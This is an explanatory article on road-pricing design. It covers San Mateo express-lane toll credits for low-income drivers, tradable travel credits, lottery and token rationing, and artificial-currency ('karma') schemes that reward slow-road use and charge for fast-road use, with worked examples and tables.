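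The researchers modeled 8,000 northbound vehicles an hour on one express lane and three free lanes. About 17 percent of the drivers had low enough incomes to receive credit. Drivers' values of time were based on local incomes, with a median of $37 an hour. With a $16 toll and little or no credit, the express lane carried about 15 percent of traffic and cut travel time by 39 percent. The real figures for September 2022 were 14 and 33 percent. However, the researchers had no data on real tolls for this road, and most drivers in 2024 paid far less than $16.

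The best design minimizes a weighted sum of low-income drivers' time costs and other drivers' time and toll costs, minus the toll revenue. The weights reflect how much the planner cares about each.

| Planner's aim | Toll | Credit for five days | Low-income drivers in express lane | Other drivers in express lane | Express lane trip (minutes) | Free lane trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
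| Low-income drivers' time only | $19 | $90 | 95% | 3% | 22.1 | 30.3 |
| Revenue only | $15 | $0 | 0% | 19% | 19.4 | 31.4 |
| Equal weights | $13 | $0 | 0% | 21% | 20.3 | 30.9 |
| Low-income weight of 10 | $10 | $0 | 0% | 23% | 22.1 | 30.3 |
| Low-income weight of 11 | $10 | $15 | 30% | 17% | 22.3 | 30.2 |
| Low-income weight of 12 | $11 | $45 | 82% | 7% | 22.6 | 30.1 |

A planner who cared only about drivers above the income limit would charge no toll, and every lane would take 28.2 minutes. If the planner weights all drivers' costs equally, tolls paid and revenue cancel out, and the planner minimizes the total money value of travel time. A poor driver's minute then counts for less, because the model ties the value of time to income. The best design therefore includes credit only when the planner counts low-income drivers' costs eleven times.

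The rows for weights of 10 and 11 have the same toll, so comparing them isolates the effect of the $15 credit. Low-income drivers' average trip falls from 30.3 minutes to about 27.8. The express lane's share of traffic stays at 19 percent, so each driver who enters with a credit replaces one who would have paid. The other drivers' average trip lengthens by about half a minute, but they pay 60 cents a day less in tolls. Jalota and colleagues compare the $15 design with the equal-weights one and report that revenue falls by 37 percent, low-income drivers' costs by 10 percent and other drivers' costs by about 1 percent. The lower toll accounts for part of these changes.

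Drivers who earn slightly too much to qualify lose the most. Their trip in the free lanes takes two minutes longer than it would with no toll, and the express lane is not worth the price to them. Jalota and colleagues suggest credits that shrink gradually as income rises. They also recommend regular payments, since at $15 a week the original $100 would run out in under seven weeks and the $200 card in about thirteen.

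The model leaves out carpools, a serious gap for this road. In 2025, 46 percent of occupancy declarations in the express lanes were for three or more people, who travel free. Drivers report occupancy themselves, and some may be cheating, but either way their cars take up space that cash or credit drivers can't use.

### Credits that drivers can sell

Participants in the San Mateo program cannot sell their toll credit. In 2011, Hai Yang and Xiaolei Wang set out the mathematics of credits that people can trade. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (Griesbach, Harks and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme, in which a government issues a fixed number of credits and sets a fixed credit charge for each road. Drivers trade the credits among themselves at a market price.

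In the two-road example, the government gives every driver half a credit and charges one credit for the variable road and none for the fixed one. Half the drivers can then use the variable road, which takes them half an hour. If all drivers value time equally, the price of a credit settles at the value of half an hour, the time saved by taking the variable road. At a lower price, everyone on the fixed road would want to buy a credit, which would push the price up, and at a higher price, drivers on the variable road would rather sell, which would push it down. Drivers on the variable road travel for half an hour and pay a quarter of an hour's worth of money for the half credit they lack. Drivers on the fixed road travel for an hour and receive the same sum for their half credit. Counting time and money together, each driver loses three quarters of an hour, as with the toll and equal refund.

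The same method works on a whole network. The government can set the charge on each road, $k_e$ credits, equal to the marginal-cost toll in hours, and issue just enough credits for the optimal traffic $x_e^*$:

$$K=\sum_e k_e\,x_e^*.$$

When the price of a credit equals the value of an hour of time, drivers choose the optimum, and the supply of credits equals demand. Drivers pay each other, and the government collects nothing. It doesn't have to promise refunds because it has already given out the value as credits.

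Fixing the number of credits also protects against misjudging how much drivers value their time. In the 1.8-hour example, the $18 toll empties the variable road if drivers value an hour at $10 instead of $20. With credits for nine tenths of the drivers, the variable road would carry nine tenths of them in both cases, and the price of a credit would settle at $18 if they value an hour at $20 and at $9 if they value it at $10. The government would still need to know how traffic affects travel times on the roads and how many trips drivers make.

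More than one market price can balance supply and demand. In the two-road example, when half the drivers value an hour at 3 and half at 1, any price from 0.5 to 1.5 works, the same range as for the toll. Griesbach and colleagues showed that a computer can quickly find the whole range if each road's travel time rises in straight-line segments.

### Cash or the fast lane

In that two-group example, the drivers with a low value of time sell their half credits and take the slow road every ordinary day. If nobody could sell, each driver would have enough credit for the fast road every other day. The table compares the average cost of a trip, in money.

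| Rule for the half credit | High group | Low group |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can sell | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Drivers trade at a price of 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Drivers trade at a price of 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Drivers trade at a price of 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

Trading makes nobody worse off, and at prices inside the range both groups gain. Jalota and colleagues do not dispute that such trades can help poorer people, but they object that the help usually comes from traveling less, or by less convenient means, and selling the unused credits. Credit that cannot be sold instead gives poorer drivers a quick and reliable trip.

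Manville (2026), in *Equity and Road Pricing*, a report from the University of California, Los Angeles, argues for giving low-income drivers money. The report distinguishes fairness from affordability, which people often confuse. A price is fair if it matches the costs that a person imposes on others, and it is affordable if people can pay it without strain. Manville imagines a pickup truck with a rich driver and a poor passenger entering a crowded freeway. If they swap seats, the truck delays everyone else just as much, so the fair toll is the same. The toll may still be too high for the poorer person, and the remedy is to help that person pay.

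Manville also warns against judging the help by whether it favors the poor on average. Spending toll revenue on buses does that, and spending it on malaria prevention abroad would do it even more, but neither helps a low-income commuter who has to drive. He prefers cash to toll credit because people can spend cash on a toll, a bus fare, a bicycle or something other than travel. Toll credit helps only people who drive, which weakens the incentive to drive less. He accepts that credit may sometimes be easier to provide.

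Judging by the San Mateo figures, low-income drivers would gain more from cash than from toll credit. With a $10 toll and $15 of credit, a low-income driver saves about eight minutes on each of one and a half trips a week. Those 12 minutes are worth about $3 to someone who values an hour at $15. Credit trips replace paid ones, so the agency loses about $15 in tolls, which it could have given the driver in cash. The credit is worth as much as the cash only to a driver who would pay about $76 to save an hour, and a driver in that much of a hurry could spend the cash on the toll.

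However, giving poorer drivers cash does not guarantee that any of them will use the fast lane. If the objection to Lexus lanes is that they sort people by income, paying poorer drivers to accept the slow lane does not address it. It is also unclear how strongly income determines who uses the lane. Manville cites Bento and others (2024), who found that on optional toll lanes, being in a hurry explains more of what people will pay than their average value of time does. He cautions that this may not hold where every lane has a toll.

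Giving low-income drivers free use of the lane would be worse than giving them cash or credit. California let solo drivers of hybrid and electric cars into its carpool lanes, and the lanes became overcrowded. People have also lent out and otherwise misused disabled parking permits. London exempted taxis from its charge for entering the center, but the exemption grew far beyond what the city had planned because ride-hail cars also qualified. A fixed credit limits overcrowding because it runs out.

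The Go Card is more flexible than toll credit but less flexible than cash, because holders can spend it on many kinds of travel but not on rent or food. The public transport agency's spokesman told Stone that $200 covers nearly 100 bus rides, compared with ten express lane trips at the highest toll. Many holders may therefore choose the bus, in which case the agency would have helped with their travel costs without getting them into the express lane.

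## One token for two days: rationing without money

Low-income drivers with a fixed toll credit save it for the days when time matters most. A planner could use similar credits to ration a fast lane for everyone without cash. This works only if people use the lane repeatedly, because drivers who use it only once have no reason to be honest about how rushed they are.

### Why a single day reveals nothing

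Suppose a fast lane has room for half the drivers, and the planner asks each of them how urgent their trip is. Everyone who gains from the lane, however little, wants the best chance of entering it, so if claiming high urgency improves that chance, everyone will claim it. Drivers answer honestly only if their answers make no difference, and then the planner may as well hold a lottery. Cai, Li and Wu (2026) point out in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* that play money doesn't help when there is one item and nothing else to buy, because people who need it badly and people who hardly need it bid alike.

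The economist Aanund Hylland proved a general version in 1980. As Elokda and colleagues state it, his theorem covers rules that choose among at least three outcomes and meet two conditions. Reporting honestly must be best for each person whatever the others report, and the rule must never pick an outcome if another would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Every such rule is a random dictatorship, which draws a person at random and picks their favorite outcome. If several outcomes tie as that person's favorite, another randomly drawn person chooses among them, and so on.

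This is less alarming on a road than it sounds. The first driver drawn takes a place in the lane and doesn't care who else gets in, so the next driver drawn takes another place, and so on until the lane is full. The result is a lottery for places. Its odds may be unequal, but Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, notes that the only random dictatorship that treats everyone equally is the one that gives each person the same chance.

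The lottery fills the lane, so it can cut total delay as much as any other rule. But it is as likely to admit a driver with a free afternoon as one who is late for work. The theorem doesn't apply to a toll, because a toll uses money, but access to the lane then also depends on what people can afford.

### Two days and one token

Elokda and colleagues use a two-day example to show how repetition helps. Each driver gets one token, which can be used for one entry to the lane on either day. Each day, a driver's urgency is equally likely to be high or low, and nobody knows their second day's urgency in advance. If more drivers offer tokens than the lane can hold, the planner draws lots, and only the drivers who enter give up their tokens.

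Suppose the lane is worth 5 to a driver on an urgent day and 1 on an ordinary day. If drivers are honest, they offer the token on the first day only when that day is urgent. Half of them do so, which fills the lane exactly. The other half enter on the second day, when their average urgency is 3. The average benefit per driver over the two days is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 5+\tfrac12\cdot 3=4.$$

A daily lottery gives each driver a one-in-two chance of a benefit that averages 3, for an expected total of 3 over two days. A planner who could see everyone's urgency would admit the urgent half each day, raising the expected total to 5.

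The token scheme falls short of 5 because some drivers have more urgent days than others. A quarter of all drivers have two urgent days but can enter only once, and another quarter have none but enter anyway. Even a fully informed planner could not do better than 4 while giving every driver exactly one entry.

If everyone else is honest, a token guarantees entry on either day. A driver who saves the token for the second day expects to get 3 from it. Using it on the first day gives an urgent driver 5 and a non-urgent driver 1, so both do best by being honest. The same is true for any two levels of urgency, because their average lies between them, so honest use is always an equilibrium.

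Honesty may stop being the best choice if other drivers behave differently. Waiting is least attractive when nobody else uses a token on the first day, because everyone then tries to enter on the second and only half succeed. With urgencies $u_h$ and $u_l$, a driver who waits then expects $(u_h+u_l)/4$. This is more than $u_l$, the benefit of entering at once on an ordinary day, only if

$$u_h > 3u_l.$$

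With urgencies of 5 and 1, waiting is still worth 1.5 to a non-urgent driver, compared with 1 for entering. With urgencies of 2 and 1, waiting is worth only 0.75, so a non-urgent driver who expects the others to hold back should enter immediately. An urgent driver should always offer the token on the first day, because anyone who loses the draw keeps it. Honesty on the first day is therefore a dominant strategy (the best choice whatever others do) when high urgency is more than three times low urgency.

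### Many days and a fixed number of claims

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) showed in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* that this idea works for almost any group decision that comes up many times. One of their examples is a vote between two people who disagree. A planner can't tell from a single vote which of them cares more, since both would claim to care a lot. But if they face two such votes, the planner can ask each person which matters more to them, and neither has a reason to lie.

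Each driver would mark every day on a calendar as urgent or ordinary. If the planner knows that drivers are urgent half the time, each must mark exactly half the days as urgent. The planner then runs the fast lane as if the calendars were true. A driver with six urgent days out of ten has to mark one of them as ordinary, but such forced lies affect only a small fraction of days over a long period. If urgency is 5 on urgent days and 1 on ordinary days, the average benefit per two days is 4 with a two-day calendar, about 4.5 with a ten-day one and about 4.8 with a hundred-day one.

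Their theorem starts from a target rule that is efficient in advance, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's expected benefit without lowering someone else's. With enough decisions, there is an equilibrium in which everyone is as truthful as the budget of claims allows and the outcomes almost always match the target. All other equilibria give people nearly the same benefits as this one. An honest person can secure nearly the target benefit whatever the others do, and groups gain almost nothing by colluding.

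Drivers do best by being honest because the target rule is efficient. A driver could swap the marks on an urgent and an ordinary day, but would then be more likely to get the lane on the day when it matters less. If the swap made the driver better off, the target rule would not have been efficient. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later corrected a bound in the paper's definition of approximate truthfulness, and the theorem still holds.

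The theorem assumes that each person's needs are independent of other people's and from one decision to the next. It also requires the planner to know how often each person has each level of need. A driver who is urgent one day in ten should get fewer urgent marks than one who is urgent every other day, but drivers asked how often they are urgent would have a reason to exaggerate. Elokda and colleagues consider this the most serious obstacle to using the method on a large scale. They add that the method doesn't suit a road that people use indefinitely, because the planner would have to issue an infinite number of tokens.

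### Credits in place of prices

Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer extended the method to schemes that normally use money. According to *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (Lin, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), their extension can imitate any monetary mechanism with artificial currency, and the efficiency loss approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Everyone starts with a fixed budget, and bidders pay whether or not they win.

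Comparing this scheme with a toll roughly explains why it can work. Suppose a $3 toll would attract exactly the urgent drivers to the lane. Over 100 days, a driver who is urgent half the time would pay about $150, so the planner instead gives each driver 150 credits and charges three per entry. Like the toll credit on Highway 101, these credits are worth saving for urgent days, so drivers treat them much like money. As with the calendar, the planner needs to know how often people are urgent, and the result doesn't protect a driver if others depart from the expected behavior.

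### What one user can secure alone

More recent work measures what a person can obtain whatever the others do, even if they all work together against that person. The planner doesn't need to know anyone's pattern of needs. The standard is ideal utility, the benefit a person would get from having the resource on their favorite days, up to a fair share α of all days. If V is the benefit on a given day and ρ(V) is the chance of getting the resource that day, ideal utility is

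$$v^*=\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}[V\rho(V)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\rho(V)]\le\alpha.$$

Suppose ten commuters share one daily pass to the fast lane, so each has a fair share of one tenth. No scheme can give all of them their ideal utility, because their favorite days sometimes clash. If each urgently needs the pass on a random tenth of days and has no use for it otherwise, someone needs it on only 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, of days. The commuters can therefore get at most 65 percent of their ideal utility on average. This ceiling falls to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, as the number of users grows. Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025) proved in *Online Resource Sharing* that this all-or-nothing pattern is the hardest case. A strategy that secures some fraction of ideal utility there can be adapted to secure the same fraction under any other pattern.

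They studied an auction in which the highest bidder gets the pass and pays that bid in credits. Over 1,000 days, each of the ten commuters would start with 100 credits and have about 100 urgent days. A commuter who bids 2 on every urgent day can win only 50 times. If the commuter bids 1.5 instead, the other nine can use their 900 credits to bid slightly more every day for almost 600 days, so the commuter can win on only about 40 urgent days. With many users, no fixed bid guarantees a commuter more than half of ideal utility.

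Random bids do better because opponents can't predict them. On urgent days, the commuter draws a bid evenly from the range between 0 and 1 + √2, or about 2.41. With many users, opponents who bid b every day, where b is at least 1, run out of credits after a fraction 1/b of the days. Until then the commuter wins an urgent day with probability 1 − b/2.41, and afterwards always wins. The fraction of urgent days won is

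$$\frac1b\left(1-\frac{b}{2.41}\right)+\left(1-\frac1b\right)=1-\frac{1}{2.41}\approx 0.59,$$

whatever b the opponents choose. A wider range of bids would raise this figure, but the commuter could then run out of credits early. Lin and colleagues also proved that no strategy of this kind, which takes no account of the remaining budget, can secure more than 60 percent. In simulations with 2 to 30 users, each got close to the ceiling when everyone bid this way.

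Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, raised the guarantee to 62.5 percent by replacing bids with simple requests. The planner draws a winner from the people who ask, and if k people asked, the winner pays

$$\frac83\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}$$

credits. A person who asks alone pays 1.33 credits, and the price approaches 2.67 as the number of requests grows. Users only have to ask on their favorite days, up to their fair share. However, if everyone does so, they have credits left over at the end and would gain by asking more often. Lin and colleagues solve this by raising prices by about 2 percent and making people ask a minimum number of times. Asking on one's favorite days is then an equilibrium that gives everyone at least 63 percent, but the guarantee against hostile opponents drops to 61 percent.

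| Scheme | Secured whatever others do, with many users | Is the strategy an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, fixed bids | 50% | No |
| Auction, random bids | 59% | No |
| Requests limited by a budget, winner drawn with preset odds | 50% | Yes, giving 63% or more |
| Requests, winner pays more when more people ask | 62.5% | No |
| The same with higher prices and a minimum number of requests | 61% | Yes, giving 63% or more |

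In the long run, a user of the auction can reach the ceiling itself by adjusting bids to the remaining time and to their share of the remaining credits. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, calls what such a user can secure the "fair floor". To find it, imagine ranking each person's need today against their own other days. With equal shares, the pass goes to whoever has the highest rank, so nobody gains by exaggerating every need. For someone with the all-or-nothing pattern of needs, the fair floor is a fraction

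$$1-(1-\alpha)^{1/\alpha}$$

of ideal utility, or 65 percent for the ten commuters. Because every user can secure this much, every equilibrium must give it to them. Csóka shows that no other way of allocating the pass could then make everyone more than 28.3 percent better off.

With ten commuters who each have an urgent trip one day in ten, the error allowed by Csóka's proof exceeds the guaranteed benefit for nearly 300 million days. The actual error may be far smaller.

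### Applying the guarantees to a road

All of these guarantees are for an item that only one person can use at a time, such as a telescope. A lane has room for many cars, so clashes are less of a problem. If 1,000 drivers share 100 places and each has an urgent trip one day in ten, about 96 percent of urgent trips can fit in the lane, compared with 65 percent when ten drivers share one pass. The proofs don't show how much of this gain a driver could secure against a hostile group.

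They also assume that one person's need is independent of everyone else's, but many people are in a hurry at once on a rainy morning or the first day of school. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) allows needs to be related in any way, but only for things that many people can share, such as telescope data. The main difficulty there is that people understate their interest so that others will pay.

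How people spend a fixed budget also shows only which of their days matter most, not how much. A driver who has one emergency a year gets no extra credits for it. Cai and colleagues show that when high needs are rare, credits may capture only a tiny part of the benefit that a wasteful test of need, such as waiting in a queue, could achieve. A queue wastes people's time, but it separates those willing to wait from those who aren't.

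A planner can ration a road indefinitely by issuing a new budget of credits every month. But a month has only about twenty working days, so differences in luck have little time to even out. In the last week, drivers with credits left will spend them on trivial trips, while drivers who have run out must use the slow lanes even for urgent ones.

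## A currency earned on the slow road and spent on the fast one

When drivers earn a currency as they travel, there is no last week in which leftover credits go to waste. Salazar, Paccagnan and colleagues (2021) designed such a scheme for two roads in *Urgency-aware optimal routing in repeated games through artificial currencies*, using units they call karma. A driver pays a fixed number of units to use the fast road and receives a fixed number for using the slow one. Drivers cannot buy or transfer units, and their balances cannot fall below zero.

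The prices are the same every day, so drivers don't have to bid as they do in most other karma schemes. Anyone who can pay is guaranteed access to the fast road.

### One rule fixes the prices

Let $p_1$ be the price of the fast road and $r_2$ the reward on the slow one, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the shares of drivers on each. Every day drivers pay $p_1x_1$ in total and receive $r_2x_2$. If they pay more than they receive, balances shrink until some people can no longer afford the fast road, and the traffic changes. If they receive more, balances grow until people can use the fast road whenever they like, and the traffic changes again. A traffic pattern can last only if

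$$p_1x_1=r_2x_2.$$

To sustain the system optimum, the conservation rule requires the planner to set the price at $x_2^*/x_1^*$ times the reward, where the stars mark the optimal shares. The planner has nothing else to decide, because doubling the price, the reward and everyone's balance would make no difference. In the two-road example, the optimum puts half the drivers on each road, so a driver might pay 10 units on the variable road and earn 10 on the fixed one. If the fixed road takes 1.8 hours, the optimum puts nine tenths of the drivers on the variable road, and a driver who pays 1 unit there must earn 9 on the fixed road.

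Conversely, any pair of prices puts a share $r_2/(p_1+r_2)$ of all trips on the fast road. If a planner misjudged the optimum and paid 15 units instead of 10 on the fixed road, 60 percent of drivers would take the variable road, and the average trip would take 0.76 hours instead of 0.75. A money toll can do far more harm if the planner misjudges what drivers' time is worth, as in the $18 toll example. The currency avoids that mistake, as a fixed number of tradable credits does, because its prices don't depend on the value of time.

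In the long run, each driver also spends as much currency as they earn, because balances cannot fall below zero and drivers have no reason to let them grow forever. In the two-road example, every driver takes each road for half their trips and averages 45 minutes per trip, whatever their income. In the 1.8-hour version, everyone makes the 108-minute trip one day in ten and the 54-minute trip on the other nine.

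Equal turns are less efficient than a toll if some people always value time more than others. In the two-group example, drivers lose time worth an average of 1.5 each, compared with 1.25 under the toll. The average is also 1.5 with half credits that nobody can sell. The currency lets people take their fast trips on the days when they matter most, but it doesn't shift fast trips from one person to another.

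### When a driver should spend

Salazar and colleagues assume that each driver plans T days beyond today and wants at least $k_{\text{ref}}$ units left at the end. A carefree driver might set this reserve to zero, while a cautious one might keep enough for one more fast trip. The driver knows today's urgency, s, but not the urgency of later days, and so uses the average, $\bar s$. If the two roads take $d_1$ and $d_2$ hours and the driver plans to spend a share z of the later days on the fast road, the task is to choose today's road and z to minimize

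$$s\,d_{\text{today}}+T\,\bar s\,\left[z\,d_1+(1-z)\,d_2\right]$$

without running out today or ending below the reserve.

Taking the fast road today leaves the driver with $p_1+r_2$ fewer units than taking the slow one, because the driver pays the price and misses the reward. Moving one later trip from the slow road to the fast one uses the same number of units. Taking the fast road today therefore means giving up one fast trip on a later day of average urgency, which is worthwhile if today is more urgent than average. The number of minutes saved doesn't affect this choice, because drivers expect the same saving on later days.

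Drivers with very small or very large balances behave differently. Salazar and colleagues found three balances at which the best choice changes:

$$k_{\text{poor}}=\max(p_1,\;k_{\text{ref}}+p_1-T r_2),$$
$$k_{\text{rich}}=\max(k_{\text{poor}},\;k_{\text{ref}}+T p_1-r_2),$$
$$k_{\text{wealthy}}=k_{\text{ref}}+(T+1)\,p_1.$$

The table applies them to the two-road example, with a price and reward of 10, a driver who plans six days ahead, and no reserve.

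| Driver | Balance | Best choice today |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Below 10 | Slow road |
| Middling | 10 to 49 | Fast road if today is more urgent than average |
| Rich | 50 to 69 | Fast road if urgency exceeds a fraction of the average, which falls from 1 to 0 as the balance rises |
| Wealthy | 70 or more | Fast road |

A wealthy driver can afford the fast road today and on all six later days, so there is no point in saving. A rich driver who took the slow road today could afford the fast road on every later day with units left over, so part of today's reward would be useless. A rich driver with a balance of $k$ therefore takes the fast road if today's urgency is at least a fraction $(k_{\text{wealthy}}-k)/(p_1+r_2)$ of its usual level. With 60 units, this fraction is one half.

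To see how much this helps, suppose a day's urgency is 1 or 5, equally often, and define the felt cost of a trip as its length times its urgency. If the planner assigned drivers to the two roads at random, the average felt cost would be 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. If every driver took the fast road on urgent days and the slow road on the others, the average would be

$$\tfrac12\,(5\times 0.5)+\tfrac12\,(1\times 1)=1.75.$$

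Drivers who follow the table get close to this. If they all start with a multiple of 10 units, their balances move in steps of 10 between 0 and 70. In the long run, a fourteenth have nothing, a fourteenth have 70, and a seventh have each of the balances in between. The drivers with nothing must take the slow road even on urgent days, and those with 70 take the fast road even when they have no reason to hurry. The average felt cost is therefore about 1.82, and drivers get six sevenths of the possible gain. Drivers who plan further ahead let their balances grow larger and reach the limits less often. Those who plan twenty days ahead would get about 95 percent of the possible gain.

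### Why traffic settles at the optimum

Salazar and colleagues proved that traffic reaches the optimum by following the balances instead of the cars. Tomorrow's balance depends only on today's balance, today's urgency and whether the driver travels at all. If the list $P_t$ gives the share of drivers at each balance on day t, then

$$P_{t+1}=A\,P_t,$$

where A is a fixed table of the probabilities of moving from one balance to another. A standard result on such tables, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, guarantees that the list settles to the same limit from any starting point, provided that each driver has some chance of staying home each day. Once the list has stopped changing, the average balance has too, so drivers pay exactly as much as they receive. The planner chose the prices so that this happens only at the optimal split.

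The proof does not depend on how urgency is distributed, but the chance of staying home matters, as the two-road example shows. If everybody starts with a balance of zero and travels every day, all balances are even multiples of 10 on one day and odd multiples on the next. In the long run, the share of drivers on the variable road alternates between 3/7 and 4/7 instead of settling at one half. The harm is small, since the average trip takes 0.755 hours on both kinds of day. The alternation stops if a few people stay home at random each day.

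Salazar and colleagues also assume in the proof that the fast road stays faster no matter how many drivers choose it, that all drivers plan equally far ahead, and that nobody starts with more units than a wealthy driver would keep. They relax all three assumptions in simulations.

### A thousand simulated drivers

In the simulation, the fast road takes one unit of time when empty and the slow road two, and the delay on each grows with the fourth power of traffic. Five percent of the 1,000 drivers stay home on an average day. Without prices, 80 percent of the drivers take the fast road, which becomes as slow as the other one, and total travel time is about 28 percent above the minimum. Total travel time is lowest when 56 percent take the fast road and 39 percent the slow one. For a fast-road price of 10, the conservation rule gives a slow-road reward of about 14.3, which Salazar and colleagues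 rounded to 14.

Total travel time settled within 0.1 percent of the optimum. Felt discomfort, which is travel time weighted by urgency, was 14 percent lower than if the planner had produced the same traffic pattern by assigning drivers at random. Perfect sorting by urgency would have reduced it by about 16 percent. In another simulation, the operator aimed to split traffic equally between the roads, with prices of +10 and −10. Felt discomfort was then about 20 percent lower, again close to what perfect sorting would achieve.

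These results do not depend much on how far ahead people plan. In the 2020 preprint of the same title, Salazar, Paccagnan and colleagues had every driver plan six days ahead. In the published version, the horizon varied between three and nine days, and the gains were the same. Total travel time still came within about 0.2 percent of the optimum when all drivers traveled every day, a case the proof does not cover.

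The simulations also show why the range of balances matters. Salazar and colleagues drew urgency from an exponential distribution, in which only 37 percent of days are more urgent than average. Drivers with middling balances take the fast road only on those days, but the optimal share is 59 percent of trips. They therefore earn faster than they spend. Their balances rise, with no change in prices, until these drivers have enough to use the fast road on less urgent days too.

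### More than two roads

With three or more parallel roads, the requirement that payments and rewards balance no longer determines the prices. Suppose three roads are priced at 10, 0 and −10 units. Payments and rewards balance if everyone takes the middle road, and also if half the drivers take each of the outer roads. *Urgency-aware Routing in Single Origin-destination Itineraries through Artificial Currencies* (Pedroso, Heemels and Salazar, 2023) therefore uses a genetic algorithm to search for prices. For each set of prices, the program works out how drivers' balances would settle and what traffic would follow, then measures how far the resulting cost is from the optimum. It combines and varies the best sets found so far to produce new ones. This method found good prices for five roads in under 500 seconds on a laptop.

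| Road | Travel time at the optimum | Share of drivers at the optimum | Price in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.561 | 8.8% | 79 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 13.1% | 63 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0% | 39 |
| 4 | 0.711 | 30.5% | 13 |
| 5 | 0.911 | 42.6% | −45 |

Drivers earn currency only on the slowest road. One trip on it earns enough for three trips on road 4 but not for one on road 2. Road 3 is empty because the operator in this example assigns a high cost to traffic there, as a city might if the road were noisy. Its price is three times that of road 4 and it is hardly any faster, so drivers have little reason to use it.

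In a simulation with these prices, the total cost came within 0.15 percent of the optimum. The discomfort drivers felt was about 8 percent lower than with random assignment, and perfect sorting would have lowered it by about 9.5 percent. But the theory is weaker than for two roads, because Pedroso, Heemels and Salazar assume without proof that each day's traffic has exactly one equilibrium and that traffic settles over time.

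Both methods also depend on a theory of how people spend units. *A Data-driven Pricing Scheme for Optimal Routing through Artificial Currencies* (van de Sanden, Schoukens and Salazar, 2022) noted that nobody had validated the theory, and presented a program that does without it. The program uses only the traffic on each road and the average and spread of the balances. It starts with ten days of random prices, ranked so that better roads cost more. From the results it builds a statistical model of how traffic and balances respond to prices, tests new pricing rules on that model, uses the best one for five days, and repeats the process.

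In a simulation of 500 drivers on three roads, the program reached the optimal traffic pattern after about two months, and the cost then stayed within 0.1 percent of the minimum. The cost was higher than with no prices on only three days, all in the random period. In a second test, on two roads, the program needed about 20 days to find the new optimum after the fast road's capacity grew by half.

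The test is not fully independent, because the simulated drivers followed the rule that Salazar and colleagues had derived. The program was not given the rule, but it has not been tested with drivers who hoard units, forget about them or misunderstand the prices. It also changes prices from day to day, which would make it harder for real drivers to decide whether to save units.

### Vehicles that take up more road

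When some vehicles take up more road than others, a planner has to decide whether their users should have equally long trips or longer ones. Pedroso, Agazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Artificial Currency Incentives in Repeated Weighted Congestion Games*, define a measure for each answer. Let $L_i$ be the average travel time over all the trips that user i has made so far, and $W_i$ the user's weight, meaning the load the user puts on a road. Then

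$$\text{inequity}=\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(L)},\qquad \text{inequality}=\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(L/W)}.$$

Inequity is the standard deviation of average travel times, and it is zero when everyone's trips take equally long on average. Inequality is the standard deviation of travel time per unit of weight. It is zero when average travel time is proportional to weight, so that a user who takes up 50 percent more road also travels 50 percent longer.

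The planner can always achieve perfect equity by charging everyone the same prices. Each user's payments and earnings then balance at the same mix of fast and slow trips, whatever their weight. The total load therefore splits between the roads in that proportion, and the conservation rule gives the right prices if $x_1^*$ and $x_2^*$ stand for loads instead of numbers of drivers.

For equality, prices must depend on weight, so that heavy users take the slow road more often. Pedroso and colleagues find a middle weight whose users face the same price and reward as under equity. Lighter users earn that same reward on the slow road but pay less for the fast one, while heavier users pay the same price for the fast road but earn less on the slow one. For each weight, the currency earned equals the currency spent at the mix of trips that gives the intended average time.

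Suppose cars with weight 1 and vans with weight 1.5 each make up half the load in the two-road example. At the optimum, the fast trip takes 30 minutes and the slow one an hour.

| Design | Car pays / earns | Van pays / earns | Car's average trip | Van's average trip | Inequity (hours) | Inequality (hours per unit of weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 0 | 0.12 |
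| Equality | 2.5 / 10 | 10 / 2.5 | 36 minutes | 54 minutes | 0.15 | 0 |

With the equality prices, cars take the fast road on 80 percent of their trips and vans on 20 percent. Each road still carries half the total load, so average travel time per unit of load is the same in both designs.

If trucks with weight 3 replace the vans, equality would require a truck's average trip to be three times as long as a car's, but the slow road takes only twice as long as the fast one. The planner gets closest to equality by letting cars use the fast road free every day and giving trucks no currency for using the slow road, so that trucks never earn enough to use the fast one. Cars then travel for 30 minutes per unit of weight and trucks for 20. Equality is impossible whenever the weights differ by a larger factor than the travel times of the two roads.

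Pedroso and colleagues found the same limit in a numerical example with the two roads Salazar and colleagues had simulated. The equity prices, 6.98 and −10, made inequity practically zero but left inequality at 0.257. The equality prices cut inequality to 0.069 but raised inequity to 0.205. Traffic reached the optimum under both designs.

The right measure for a road depends on who is in the vehicles. Charging a delivery company more for its larger vans is easy to justify. But a bus also takes up more room than a car, so under equality prices its passengers would spend more time on the slow road than people driving alone, even though each passenger takes up much less road.

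### Drivers who do not fit the model

All of these results concern people who travel between the same two places. Suppose instead that 40 percent of drivers in the two-road example live where only the variable road reaches the city. They could never earn units, so the planner would have to let them drive free. The optimum still puts half of all drivers on the variable road, which leaves room for only a sixth of the people who have a choice. Those people would pay 50 units to use the variable road and earn 10 on the fixed one. Their trips would average 55 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for the drivers without a choice. Everyone's average trip would still be shorter than the original hour, but the currency would share the burden equally only among people with the same options. Salazar and colleagues left networks with many origins and destinations to later work.

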